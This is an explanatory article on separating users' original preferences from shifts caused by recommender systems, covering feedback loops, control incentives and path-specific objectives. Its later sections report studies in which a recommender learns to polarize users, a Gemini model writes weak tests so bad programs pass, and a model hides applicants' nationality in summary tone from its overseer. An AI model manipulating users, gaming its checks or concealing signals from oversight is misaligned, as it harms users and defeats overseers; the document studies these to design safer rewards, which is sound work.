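# Separating users' original preferences from the changes a recommender system causes

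## How recommendations both reveal and change what users prefer

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a user sees from a collection too large to look through. Such systems choose the next video on TikTok and YouTube, order the posts on Facebook and X, and fill the home pages of Netflix and Amazon. Amazon launched the first large and widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies did not adopt them until the 2010s.

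Recommender systems infer users' tastes from their behaviour, such as which videos they finish and which they skip. But users can react only to what a system shows them, and what it shows them may have changed their tastes. Some proposals for safer recommenders need an estimate of what each user liked or believed before the recommendations started. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can obtain such an estimate, and some doubt that these original preferences exist.

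### From a log of clicks to a prediction

A recommender system works from an interaction log, which records the items it showed each user and the user's clicks, ratings or viewing time. Each item shown counts as an exposure, whether or not the user clicked on it. The system uses the log to estimate how likely the user is to engage with each item it could show next, and it ranks the most likely first. Platforms define engagement differently. Facebook has used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube has used expected watch time. Companies optimize for these immediate reactions because they can measure the response to every exposure, whereas nobody has a good way to measure how showing a single post affects the user's satisfaction months later. Users still engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, according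 to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

One person's log is rarely enough for such predictions. According to the same source, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, which is still a small fraction of the videos TikTok could show. Recommender systems usually address this with collaborative filtering, which predicts how a user would react to a video from the reactions of users with similar records.

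Ungar and Foster (1998), in *Clustering Methods for Collaborative Filtering*, illustrated the grouping of people and films with an example of five people and six films. Lyle, Ellen and Jason like films labeled foreign, Fred and Dean like action films, and almost everyone likes *Star Wars*. The table has a "yes" for five of the nine pairings of Lyle's group with the three foreign films, so the estimated chance that a member of this group likes a foreign film is 5/9. For Fred and Dean, it is 0 out of 6. Lyle has no recorded reaction to the foreign film *Whispers*, but the model gives him a 5/9 chance of liking it, the same as everyone else in his group. Ungar and Foster warned that a variant that sorts people by groups of films rather than by single films "smears out" the data and may over-generalize.

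Lyle's group is a user cluster, a set of users a system treats as having the same tastes. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe collaborative filtering as a search for clusters of people who behave alike online, on the assumption that they want similar things. Real clusters can be very large. In 2017 Quartz reported that Netflix had sorted its 93 million members into roughly 1,300 "taste communities" and made recommendations from what was popular in each. At Amazon, Wang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale*, grouped 38 million customers by summaries of their shopping habits and by household attributes such as the ages of children. Their system computes recommendations for one representative of each cluster and gives the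 same ones to the other members, which cut the computation about fiftyfold. At Meta, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A hierarchy tree data structure for behavior-based user segment representation*, used the most popular items among a segment's active users to represent the tastes of members who seldom use the product.

Other methods, such as matrix factorization, do not use explicit clusters. Matrix factorization came to prominence in a prize contest that Netflix opened in 2006. It gives each user a short list of numbers and each film a matching list, then adjusts both until their products roughly reproduce the recorded ratings. Predictions for one user still borrow from other users' data, because a film's numbers depend on everyone who rated it. Both kinds of method therefore use pooled data, which is interaction data from many users combined to produce one estimate for all of them.

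### The feedback loop

Let x₀ be a user's original preference, meaning what the user likes or believes before the recommendations under study. Friends and advertising have usually already shaped this preference. Let xₜ be the influenced preference, meaning what the same user likes or believes after t exposures. At step t the system shows a recommendation uₜ, and the user clicks (cₜ = 1) or does not (cₜ = 0), depending on both xₜ and uₜ. The system logs the result and uses the log to choose uₜ₊₁. The exposure may also change the user's preference from xₜ to xₜ₊₁.

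Users' preferences affect what they click, their clicks affect what the system shows them later, and what it shows them may change their preferences. Only the first click, c₀, comes directly from the user's original preference, x₀, because the system could already have altered the preference behind every later click.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models the feedback between one reader and one news aggregator. The reader's opinion is a number between −1 and +1, each article takes a position of −1 or +1, and the chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position. A reader with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on a +1 article with probability 0.6 and on a −1 article with probability 0.4. The aggregator mostly shows whichever position has drawn the higher share of clicks so far, and each article moves the reader's opinion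 a little toward its own position. In this model, personalised recommendations made opinions more extreme, and readers with more extreme opinions clicked more.

Rossi and colleagues' model assumes that exposure influences users, but whether real feeds do so is an empirical question, and the evidence looked thin until recently. Large experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, had switched users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found little effect on their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinion toward more conservative positions. A press summary from Nature Asia, *X's algorithm may influence political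 attitudes* (2026), reports that the effects persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. If that is right, turning the algorithm off does not return users to x₀, and the earlier null results are weak evidence that earlier exposure had no effect.

Many recommender algorithms ignore how recommendations change preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) points out that standard matrix factorization assumes a single table of ratings that stays the same over time, even though the system changes those ratings. The system's running estimate of a user's preferences can also differ from both the original preferences, x₀, and the current ones, xₜ. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, calls a mismatch between the estimate and the user's true preferences "embedding bias"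 and describes how fresh data can correct it. However, fresh clicks pull the estimate toward the user's current preferences and do nothing to bring it closer to x₀.

### Three users with the same clicks

Suppose a video platform's log for the past month contains 40 clicks on cycling videos from each of three users. Here x₀ and xₜ are the chances that a user clicks on a cycling video when one appears.

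| User | x₀ | xₜ | Cycling videos shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Boris | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose three users of a video platform each clicked on 40 cycling videos. Anna always liked cycling, Boris came to like it through exposure to the videos, and Carla has always been lukewarm about it but was shown little else. An analyst who has only the clicks cannot tell the three apart. Data on what each user was shown would distinguish Carla, because she clicked on 40 of 100 cycling videos while Anna and Boris each clicked on 40 of 50. To tell Anna from Boris, the analyst would also need records from before Boris's preference changed, and those would help only if the platform had shown him some cycling videos at the time.

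Even if a log shows Boris's click rate climbing from 0.2 to 0.8, it doesn't show why. Something other than the recommendations may have contributed, such as a friend giving him a bicycle. The induced shift is the part of the difference between x₀ and xₜ that the recommendations caused. If the bicycle alone would have raised Boris's preference to 0.5, the induced shift is 0.3, although his preference moved by 0.6.

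Boris is an example of changed preference, and Carla of selection by exposure, since her clicks depend on what the system chose to show. A small difference in scores can produce a case like Carla's. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) separates the chance that a system shows an item from the chance that the user likes it. Both rise with the item's score, but they can rise at very different rates. In a system with two items, scored 1.0 and 0.8, the paper's formula for liking gives the user a 73% chance of liking the first and a 69% chance of liking the second. Its formula for showing items has a setting for how strongly the system favours high scores, and with that setting at 10, the first item gets 88% of the recommendations. If the predictions about liking are accurate, 100 recommendations produce about 64 clicks on the first item and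 8 on the second, even though the user likes the two almost equally.

Dividing clicks by exposures corrects this distortion if the system showed both items often enough. It cannot help with an item that the system never showed. It also does not correct for position on the page. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is partly due to its position.

### Identifiability and influence diagrams

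A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one value that it could have. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat each observed rating as the sum of a true rating and a contribution from the recommender. Here are two ways to split an observed rating of 4:

4 = 4 + 0  
4 = 1 + 3

The true rating is 4 on one line and 1 on the other, and the observation fits both. Unlike an ordinary shortage of data, this problem can't be solved by collecting more totals. Measuring either part separately would solve it, as would a strong enough assumption about how the parts are related. Sinha and colleagues state that the separation is impossible without strong modeling assumptions. They adopt five, which among other things rule out cases where the recommender's effects dominate the ratings.

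Researchers use causal influence diagrams to study whether a system can benefit from changing its users, which is a separate question from identifiability, or what an analyst can work out from data. In Everitt, Carey and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* (2021), such a diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a circle. It marks an agent's decision and the utility the agent is to maximize, and treats all other variables as structure. In the paper's recommender example, the decision is which posts to show, the utility is clicks, and the user's opinion is a structure node. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what suits them. Another path runs from posts to opinion to clicks, so the system can collect more clicks by influencing the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues call that possibility an instrumental control incentive.

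The diagram's arrows cannot form a cycle, so drawing the feedback loop requires a separate node for each time step (x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on). The diagram can show that an incentive to change opinions is possible, but not how large the induced shift would be.

### What an estimate of x₀ would be good for

Safety researchers want to know x₀, users' original preferences, mainly because a recommender can earn clicks by changing what users prefer. A system trained on clicks gets the same reward whether a user arrived with a taste or acquired it from the recommendations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues of an algorithm that learns by trial and error which sequences of recommendations earn the most reward. The algorithm learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones catering to the polarization would succeed more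 consistently. If designers could score recommendations against x₀ instead, the algorithm would get no extra reward for clicks that resulted from the polarization.

Measuring harm also requires knowing x₀, the user's original preferences. Anna and Boris now watch the same cycling videos, which few people would mind. But if the videos were about extreme dieting, whether the platform had harmed Boris would depend on what he preferred at the start.

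Users' initial opinions can also affect comparisons between recommender designs. In simulations by Davidson and Ye, a population that began with neutral opinions was more prone to polarization after exposure to the recommender, while one that began polarized did not become more so. If engineers test two designs on different populations, the results could therefore differ because of the users' initial opinions rather than the designs.

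Researchers have taken four main views of what to do about x₀. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of users' original opinions predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. A second view objects that such a model has to be built from data pooled across groups of users, which doesn't clearly separate their opinions before recommendations from their opinions after. Carroll and colleagues, whose work Lankireddy and colleagues summarize, take a third view and would learn from data how recommendations change preferences, so that a system can avoid undesirable shifts. The fourth view is that there may be no untouched preference to recover. Even Sinha and colleagues, who set out to compute true ratings, call them a "convenient fiction".

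## Rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from original opinions

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) sets out the case for rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks. The paper is an early version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

In the notation introduced above, an ordinary recommender maximizes the expected number of actual clicks:

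c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

The redesigned recommender maximizes predicted clicks:

p(x₀, u₀) + p(x₀, u₁) + p(x₀, u₂) + …

Here p(x₀, u) is the predicted chance that a user with the original preference x₀ would click on item u. Early recommendations can increase later actual clicks by changing the user's current preference, xₜ, but they add nothing to later predicted clicks because they cannot change x₀.

### Control incentives and the path criterion

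Carey and colleagues built the proposal on a general account of which things an agent benefits from controlling. Their example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. The decision can change attendance, and attendance can change test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness also keeps students away, but putting a lecture online doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on it. An earlier definition included anything the agent would want to control, even if it had no way to do so. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

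For the exact definition, let D be the agent's decision, X some variable and U the agent's total utility. Write X_d for the value X would take if the agent chose d. Write U(X_d) for the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation that can arise and some alternative decision d satisfy

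E[U(X_d) | situation] ≠ E[U | situation].

We keep the agent's best decision, replace only X with the value it would have had under another decision, and check whether expected utility changes.

Carey and colleagues proved that a causal influence diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility:

D → … → X → … → U

Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the replacement makes no difference and there is no incentive, whatever the model's parameters are. With such a path, we can always construct a model that has the incentive. In one such model, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to zero. The best decision is then 1, and replacing X with its value under decision 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. A path therefore makes an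 incentive possible but does not guarantee one.

In the recommender diagram, a path runs from posts to influenced opinions to clicks, which are the system's utility. Carey and colleagues suggest that a system might exploit this path by making users more emotional, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. Removing either arrow would break the path. Designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, because people react to what they read, but the arrow from opinions to utility exists only because someone chose to reward clicks. If designers instead reward clicks predicted from users' original opinions, users still change their minds and act on their new opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility.

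Everitt and colleagues merged this work with an earlier preprint in 2021 and renamed the concept an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a means of gaining utility. They separated it from "value of control", which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can do so. Original opinions have value of control, because a recommender would earn more from users whose original tastes were easier to satisfy. But no arrow runs from posts to original opinions, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. The redesigned system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it would still deliver posts that suit each user.

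If the diagram is right, the result holds however strongly posts influence people and whatever learning algorithm the recommender uses. Designers don't have to decide which political views users should hold, or recognize manipulation when it happens. The design also doesn't reward the recommender for keeping people as they are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender penalized for every change of opinion could increase its reward by hiding a good argument from someone the argument would persuade.

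This approach depends on the click model. Everitt and colleagues require it to predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

### Cats, pandas and five links

Suppose a site offers a user five links in turn, each at the end of the previous post, and the user either clicks the next link or leaves. Users click a link to a cat post 50% of the time. They click the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link.

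Five cat links bring in 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 expected clicks. Five panda links bring in 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 expected clicks, because 40 of every 100 users click all five and the other 60 leave at once. A model that keeps users' opinions fixed at their original values gives every panda link a 40% chance of a click, so it predicts only 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 clicks for the panda series.

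| Series | Expected actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

A system that earns actual clicks shows pandas, and a system that earns predicted clicks shows cats.

The same numbers fit the definition of a control incentive. Under the ordinary reward, the best decision is to show panda posts, which is worth 2.0. If the recommender still shows panda posts but the user has the opinion that cat posts would have produced, the value falls to 0.66. Because the value changes, there is a control incentive on the user's opinion. Under the redesigned reward, the best decision is to show cat posts, which is worth 0.97. If the user instead has the opinion that panda posts would have produced, the value stays at 0.97 because the reward doesn't depend on the new opinion, so there is no control incentive.

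The redesigned system collects about 97 clicks per 100 users instead of 200, so a company that judges its recommender by clicks would consider it a failure. The redesign also doesn't stop opinions from changing. If panda links had started at 60%, the redesigned system would have shown pandas for their original appeal and created the same enthusiasts as a side effect.

### An algorithm that learned to polarize

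The panda strategy is easy to find because the example spells it out. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used the polarization simulation mentioned earlier to test whether an algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement.

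Each simulated user received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in one form of influence, in which articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This is a simplified version of an effect reported in studies of social media. The recommender had no access to users' click probabilities, only a running count of what it had recommended and what the user had clicked.

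The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They chose the basic version over the neural-network version that industry favours because the basic one provably converges on the best policy. The recommender would therefore learn to tamper if tampering increased its long-run reward.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, when these users leaned further left, it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, it followed the user's initial tastes. The three phases appeared again with four users who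 were not in its training data.

The recommender can lose clicks in the second quarter and regain them in the second half. Each time it shows the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.3 expected clicks, which adds up to a little over two if it does so for the whole quarter. The 15 recommendations in the second half would make up for that loss if the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles had risen from 40% to 55%.

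Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best average. It got a similar total number of clicks. Polarizing users therefore brought in few extra clicks, yet repeated training runs kept producing that strategy. This is encouraging for the redesigned reward, since giving up such strategies may sacrifice far fewer clicks than it does in the panda example. The simulation provides little evidence about how often real recommenders polarize people, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that they could be polarized.

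Kasirzadeh and Evans did not consider predicted clicks an easy solution. They asked how anyone could learn a detailed enough model of a user's preferences, and how that model could follow changes the recommender did not cause. For example, someone who independently became interested in politics would still get little political content, because the system would be using an outdated model.

### Path-specific objectives

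One answer to the problem of outdated models is to let the predicted preferences change, but only as they would have without the recommender's influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea in general terms in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the agent's environment into a robust part and a delicate part. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. They give political beliefs as an example. People may not agree on any ranking of these beliefs, and it might be unethical to build one into a system.

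A path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate state. For a recommender whose delicate state is users' preferences, the value of a recommendation is the number of clicks expected if the system makes that recommendation while preferences develop as they would have under some default. Farquhar and colleagues call this default development the "natural" distribution. It must not depend on the recommendation being evaluated, because the objective would then again include the effect that posts have on reward by changing preferences.

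They describe three ways to choose the substitute.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the calculation | When it is suitable | Version in their recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that a trusted alternative policy would have produced | When designers can simulate the whole system well | Uniformly random recommendations |
| State | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually develop | When designers know the usual course of change | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
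| Fixed | Those recorded at one moment | When designers can record them and expect little change | Preferences at the start |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three baselines and regard the other two as heuristics. Everitt and colleagues' separately trained preference model is a fixed baseline.

Boris's chance of clicking on a cycling video rose from 0.2 to 0.8, but the bicycle his friend gave him would have raised it only to 0.5 on its own. A reward for actual clicks credits the next cycling video with 0.8. A fixed baseline from the start credits it with 0.2, which ignores the effect of the bicycle. A policy baseline would credit it with 0.5, plus whatever random recommendations would have added, but only if the designers' simulation somehow included the bicycle.

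The time at which a fixed baseline is measured also matters, as another example in the paper shows. An agent has the goal of reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The long path earns 1 point and the short path, once clear, earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under a fixed baseline, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay in place, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it now calculates from the person's new position.

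A recommender that measured Boris's opinion again before every decision would likewise start from his current 0.8. It would gain nothing by pushing him further, and it would not need an estimate of x₀. But it would treat all the changes that past recommendations had caused in his opinion as his own taste. The design needs an estimate of x₀ only if it is also meant to stop the system from benefiting from past influence.

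### Drift in a simulated audience

Farquhar and colleagues tested the three baselines in a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built to study changes in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by ending up with an audience that is easier to predict.

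In the simulation, users who like what they see come back more often, and every user becomes more interested in whatever topic the system shows. Each recommender learns only from its latest predictions. Population-based training runs many recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Recommenders that have made their users more predictable tend to score well when this happens, so the selection can favour recommenders that influence users, even though none of them plans ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that adding population-based training raised accuracy and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

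Krueger and colleagues' remedy was context swapping, which moves recommenders between separate copies of the environment. A recommender that gives up clicks now to shape its audience soon loses that audience to another recommender. They first tried this on a much simpler game, in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A short-sighted learner should never cooperate, but learners under population-based training often did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although in one setting with small populations it still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

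Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation for 2,000 steps with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust because, in their view, a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. When selecting the best recommenders, they calculated each score using substitute interests instead of the actual ones.

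All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it. It made the recommenders more accurate in the long run, and accurate recommenders repeatedly show users the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the separate environments drift apart over time, so a swapped recommender does not face the audience it would have had if its own earlier choices had changed no one.

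Even random recommendations caused some drift, since every exposure in this simulation increases interest. Removing the incentive therefore eliminated only part of the drift. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if undirected action is unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable states. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live with influences that pull them in many directions, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

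The method was also easier to apply in the simulation, because the researchers could look up each user's starting interests, x₀, in a table stored by the program. A real platform would have to estimate x₀, and path-specific effects that extend over several steps cannot be identified from experiments without further assumptions.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Some recent proposals try to address a recommender's influence without redesigning its reward. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) relies on users to protect their "innate preferences" by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. This approach is based partly on a psychological theory that people drift back to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. In the X experiment described earlier, political effects reportedly persisted after users left the algorithmic feed, which gives some reason to doubt that people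 always return to their baseline.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider it implausible to prevent AI systems from having any influence on preferences. They would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being within limits, such as limits on how much it may change the person's preferences or beliefs and how much the person may later regret how things went. Someone would have to decide which changes are acceptable, a judgment that Carey and colleagues meant their design to avoid.

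*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, still cites Everitt and colleagues on instrumental control incentives but classifies their analysis as descriptive. The paper itself installs an incentive in a running agent and measures whether the agent's behaviour changes. No comparable test has yet shown how a live recommender would respond to the redesigned click reward.

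The closest successor applies the idea to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on the reward for its current action and an overseer's judgment of how useful that action will be later, but not on rewards from later steps. The agent therefore has no control incentive on any later state, by the path criterion. The paper describes the recommender of Everitt and colleagues as a special case that uses only the prediction and no reward from the environment.

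In one test, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. After training with MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but did better on independent ones. As with the cat posts, using MONA means giving up some reward, including the reward from good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. MONA also cannot correct misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. The redesigned recommender has the same limitation, because it is still rewarded for the predicted click on a misleading headline that would have fooled the original user.

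Another MONA experiment is relevant to how the click model should be built. A language model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. MONA prevented this as long as the overseer's judgment was independent of the outcome. The hidden signals returned when the researchers replaced that judgment with the result of passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, because the summaries could still influence the copy's decisions even though it could not learn.

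A click model that keeps learning from users' latest clicks would also reopen the path. Recommendations would change opinions, the new opinions would change clicks, and the clicks would change the predictions that determine the reward. Commercial recommenders do retrain on behaviour that the platform has altered. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a campaign meant to weaken engagement loops instead raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, with effects that lasted for weeks after it ended. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm adjusting to an existing demand for the promoted content, which the campaign revealed. The algorithm would have adjusted in the same way if the campaign had created the demand. To keep the path closed, designers would have to train the click model on behaviour that the recommendations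 had not yet influenced.

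## Why click data pooled across groups of users blur before and after

One objection to the redesigned reward is that real click data cannot supply the click model it needs. Each user produces uninfluenced clicks only briefly, because every post the system shows may affect later clicks, and one person's past clicks are too few to model that person's original opinions accurately. Even a rough version of the design would therefore have to combine clicks from many people, for example by sorting users into interest groups and predicting each user's clicks from the group's. But a group's data mix the reactions of people who have seen almost no suggested posts with those of people who have seen many, which makes it very hard to separate what users thought before seeing the posts from what they thought afterwards.

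A platform usually knows when it showed each post, but timestamps alone don't separate before from after in pooled data, because the members of a group joined at different times. On any given day, a group of cycling fans may include someone who signed up that morning and someone who has watched cycling videos for four years, so no single date in the log can serve as "before" for the whole group.

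Pooling also lets the recommender's effect on some users distort the estimates for others. The model gives a new user who has seen no recommendations the group's predicted click rate, which comes mostly from members who have seen many. The model can therefore be wrong about the original opinions of someone the recommender has never influenced.

### A topic that grows on people

Suppose users in group L start with a 0.3 chance of clicking on a post about some topic, and users in group H start with a 0.6 chance. Each post they see on the topic adds 0.1 to that chance, whether or not they click. The system shows two of these posts to each L user and four to each H user.

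| | 1st post | 2nd post | 3rd post | 4th post | Pooled click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L users | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | – | 0.35 |
| H users | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The pooled rates overstate the original preferences of both groups. The error is 0.05 for L and 0.15 for H, because H users saw more posts. If users start with a click chance of p and see n posts, each of which adds δ to that chance, the pooled rate is

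p + δ(n − 1)/2.

An analyst who knows only the pooled rates and the number of posts cannot work out p, because δ is also unknown. If δ is 0.1, the original preferences are 0.3 and 0.6. If δ is 0, they are 0.35 and 0.75, and the recommendations have influenced nobody. If δ is −0.05, meaning the posts bore people, they are 0.375 and 0.825. All three explanations fit the same two pooled rates, so adding more users would make those rates more precise without showing which explanation is correct.

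The error can change what the system recommends. Suppose H users also have a steady 0.7 chance of clicking on a second topic. Their original preferences favour the second topic by 0.7 to 0.6, but the pooled estimate favours the first by 0.75 to 0.7. The redesigned reward would then give the recommender credit for interest that earlier recommendations had created.

Clustering users by their clicks adds a further error. After three exposures, an L user has a 0.6 chance of clicking, the same as an H user who has seen nothing. Over the next three posts, both users' chances rise from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8. If the log begins after the L user's third exposure, click data cannot distinguish the two users, however much is collected. A clustering algorithm that groups them together is right about their current tastes, but group H's pooled rate of 0.75 then becomes the estimate of the L user's original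 preference, which was 0.3.

### Using only first contacts

If the log records the order of each user's exposures, the analyst can keep only each user's first contact with the topic. Pooling these first contacts gives the correct values, 0.3 for group L and 0.6 for group H. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that any pooling across users destroys the distinction. In this example, the distinction is lost by pooling across exposures and by clustering users on clicks that earlier exposures had influenced.

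Keeping only first contacts discards much of the data. With 100 users in each group, the full log has 600 exposures, of which only 200 are first contacts. For group H, the standard error of the estimate rises from about 0.02 to about 0.05. The first-contact estimate is still better, because the full-log estimate is off by 0.15 despite its smaller standard error. A real platform would lose far more than two-thirds of its data, since it may show a user the same popular topic hundreds of times.

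First contacts with a topic also have a selection problem. A recommender tends to introduce a topic to users it predicts will like it, so their first reactions overstate everyone else's interest. A user's first cycling video may also come after a year of fitness videos, which could already have changed how the user feels about cycling.

An experiment gives some reason to worry about such carry-over. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers read ten comics from each of five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Forty participants saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have matched if ratings depended only on the comics. Liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher in rotation, with a 95% confidence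 interval of 0.30 to 0.84, and conservative ones scored 0.45 points higher.

The whole session took less than half an hour, so the difference may reflect boredom with repetition more than a lasting change of taste. Even so, it would distort a click model. The two groups would look identical in a log that recorded only how many comics of each kind a person had read.

The system can learn little about an individual even from a first contact that it hasn't influenced, because each person contributes only one click or refusal. To predict that person's original preference, the system has to use data from similar people, and it has to identify those people without using influenced clicks.

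### Grouping users before exposure

Analysts can form groups from traits recorded before the first recommendation, such as age, region or answers to a sign-up survey, because the recommender cannot have influenced them. Many of the attributes that companies use for clustering, such as "frequent buyer", summarize behaviour on the platform, which the recommender may already have influenced.

Traits such as age often predict taste poorly. If an age band contains equal numbers of L and H users, its first-contact rate is 0.45, which is 0.15 too high for the L users and 0.15 too low for the H users. For H users, this error is as large as the one in the original pooled rate. It is still preferable in a safety design, because a recommender cannot raise its reward by changing someone's age.

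A detailed sign-up survey would separate L from H more reliably, but only for people willing to fill it in, and only on topics the designers thought to ask about. Users who joined years ago usually didn't take one, and surveying them now would measure preferences the recommender has already influenced.

### One post per user

Carey and colleagues suggest training the click model by showing each user only one post. This is stricter than using the first contact with each topic, because it also excludes influence from posts on other topics. A platform could instead keep recommending as usual and leave all reactions after the first post out of the training data.

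The platform would then have to do without almost all of its data. Estimating a click rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 reactions. Doing this for each combination of 20 groups of users and 1,000 topics would take two million new users, since each contributes one reaction. A large platform could manage that, but replacing the 1,000 topics with a million individual videos would raise the number to two billion.

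The platform would also have to choose the single post at random, or at least record the probability of each choice. Otherwise the first reactions would again come mainly from users the system expected to be interested. Some newcomers would leave, because random posts are often unappealing.

Less obviously, collaborative filtering stops working when each user sees only one post. In the film example from Ungar and Foster, Lyle's predicted interest in *Whispers* came from people who had reacted to some of the same films as he had. If each person reacts to only one film, there is no way to tell whether people who like one foreign film tend to like another. The click model would have to personalize using only traits recorded in advance. Showing one post per user does solve the timing problem, but it could make recommendations much worse, whether the platform judges them by profit or by users'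 satisfaction.

### Assuming that posts are independent

The other suggestion from Carey and colleagues, which does not require giving up any data, is to use a prediction model that assumes a user's chance of clicking on a post does not depend on earlier posts. A recommender rewarded according to such a model's predictions would gain nothing from the panda strategy.

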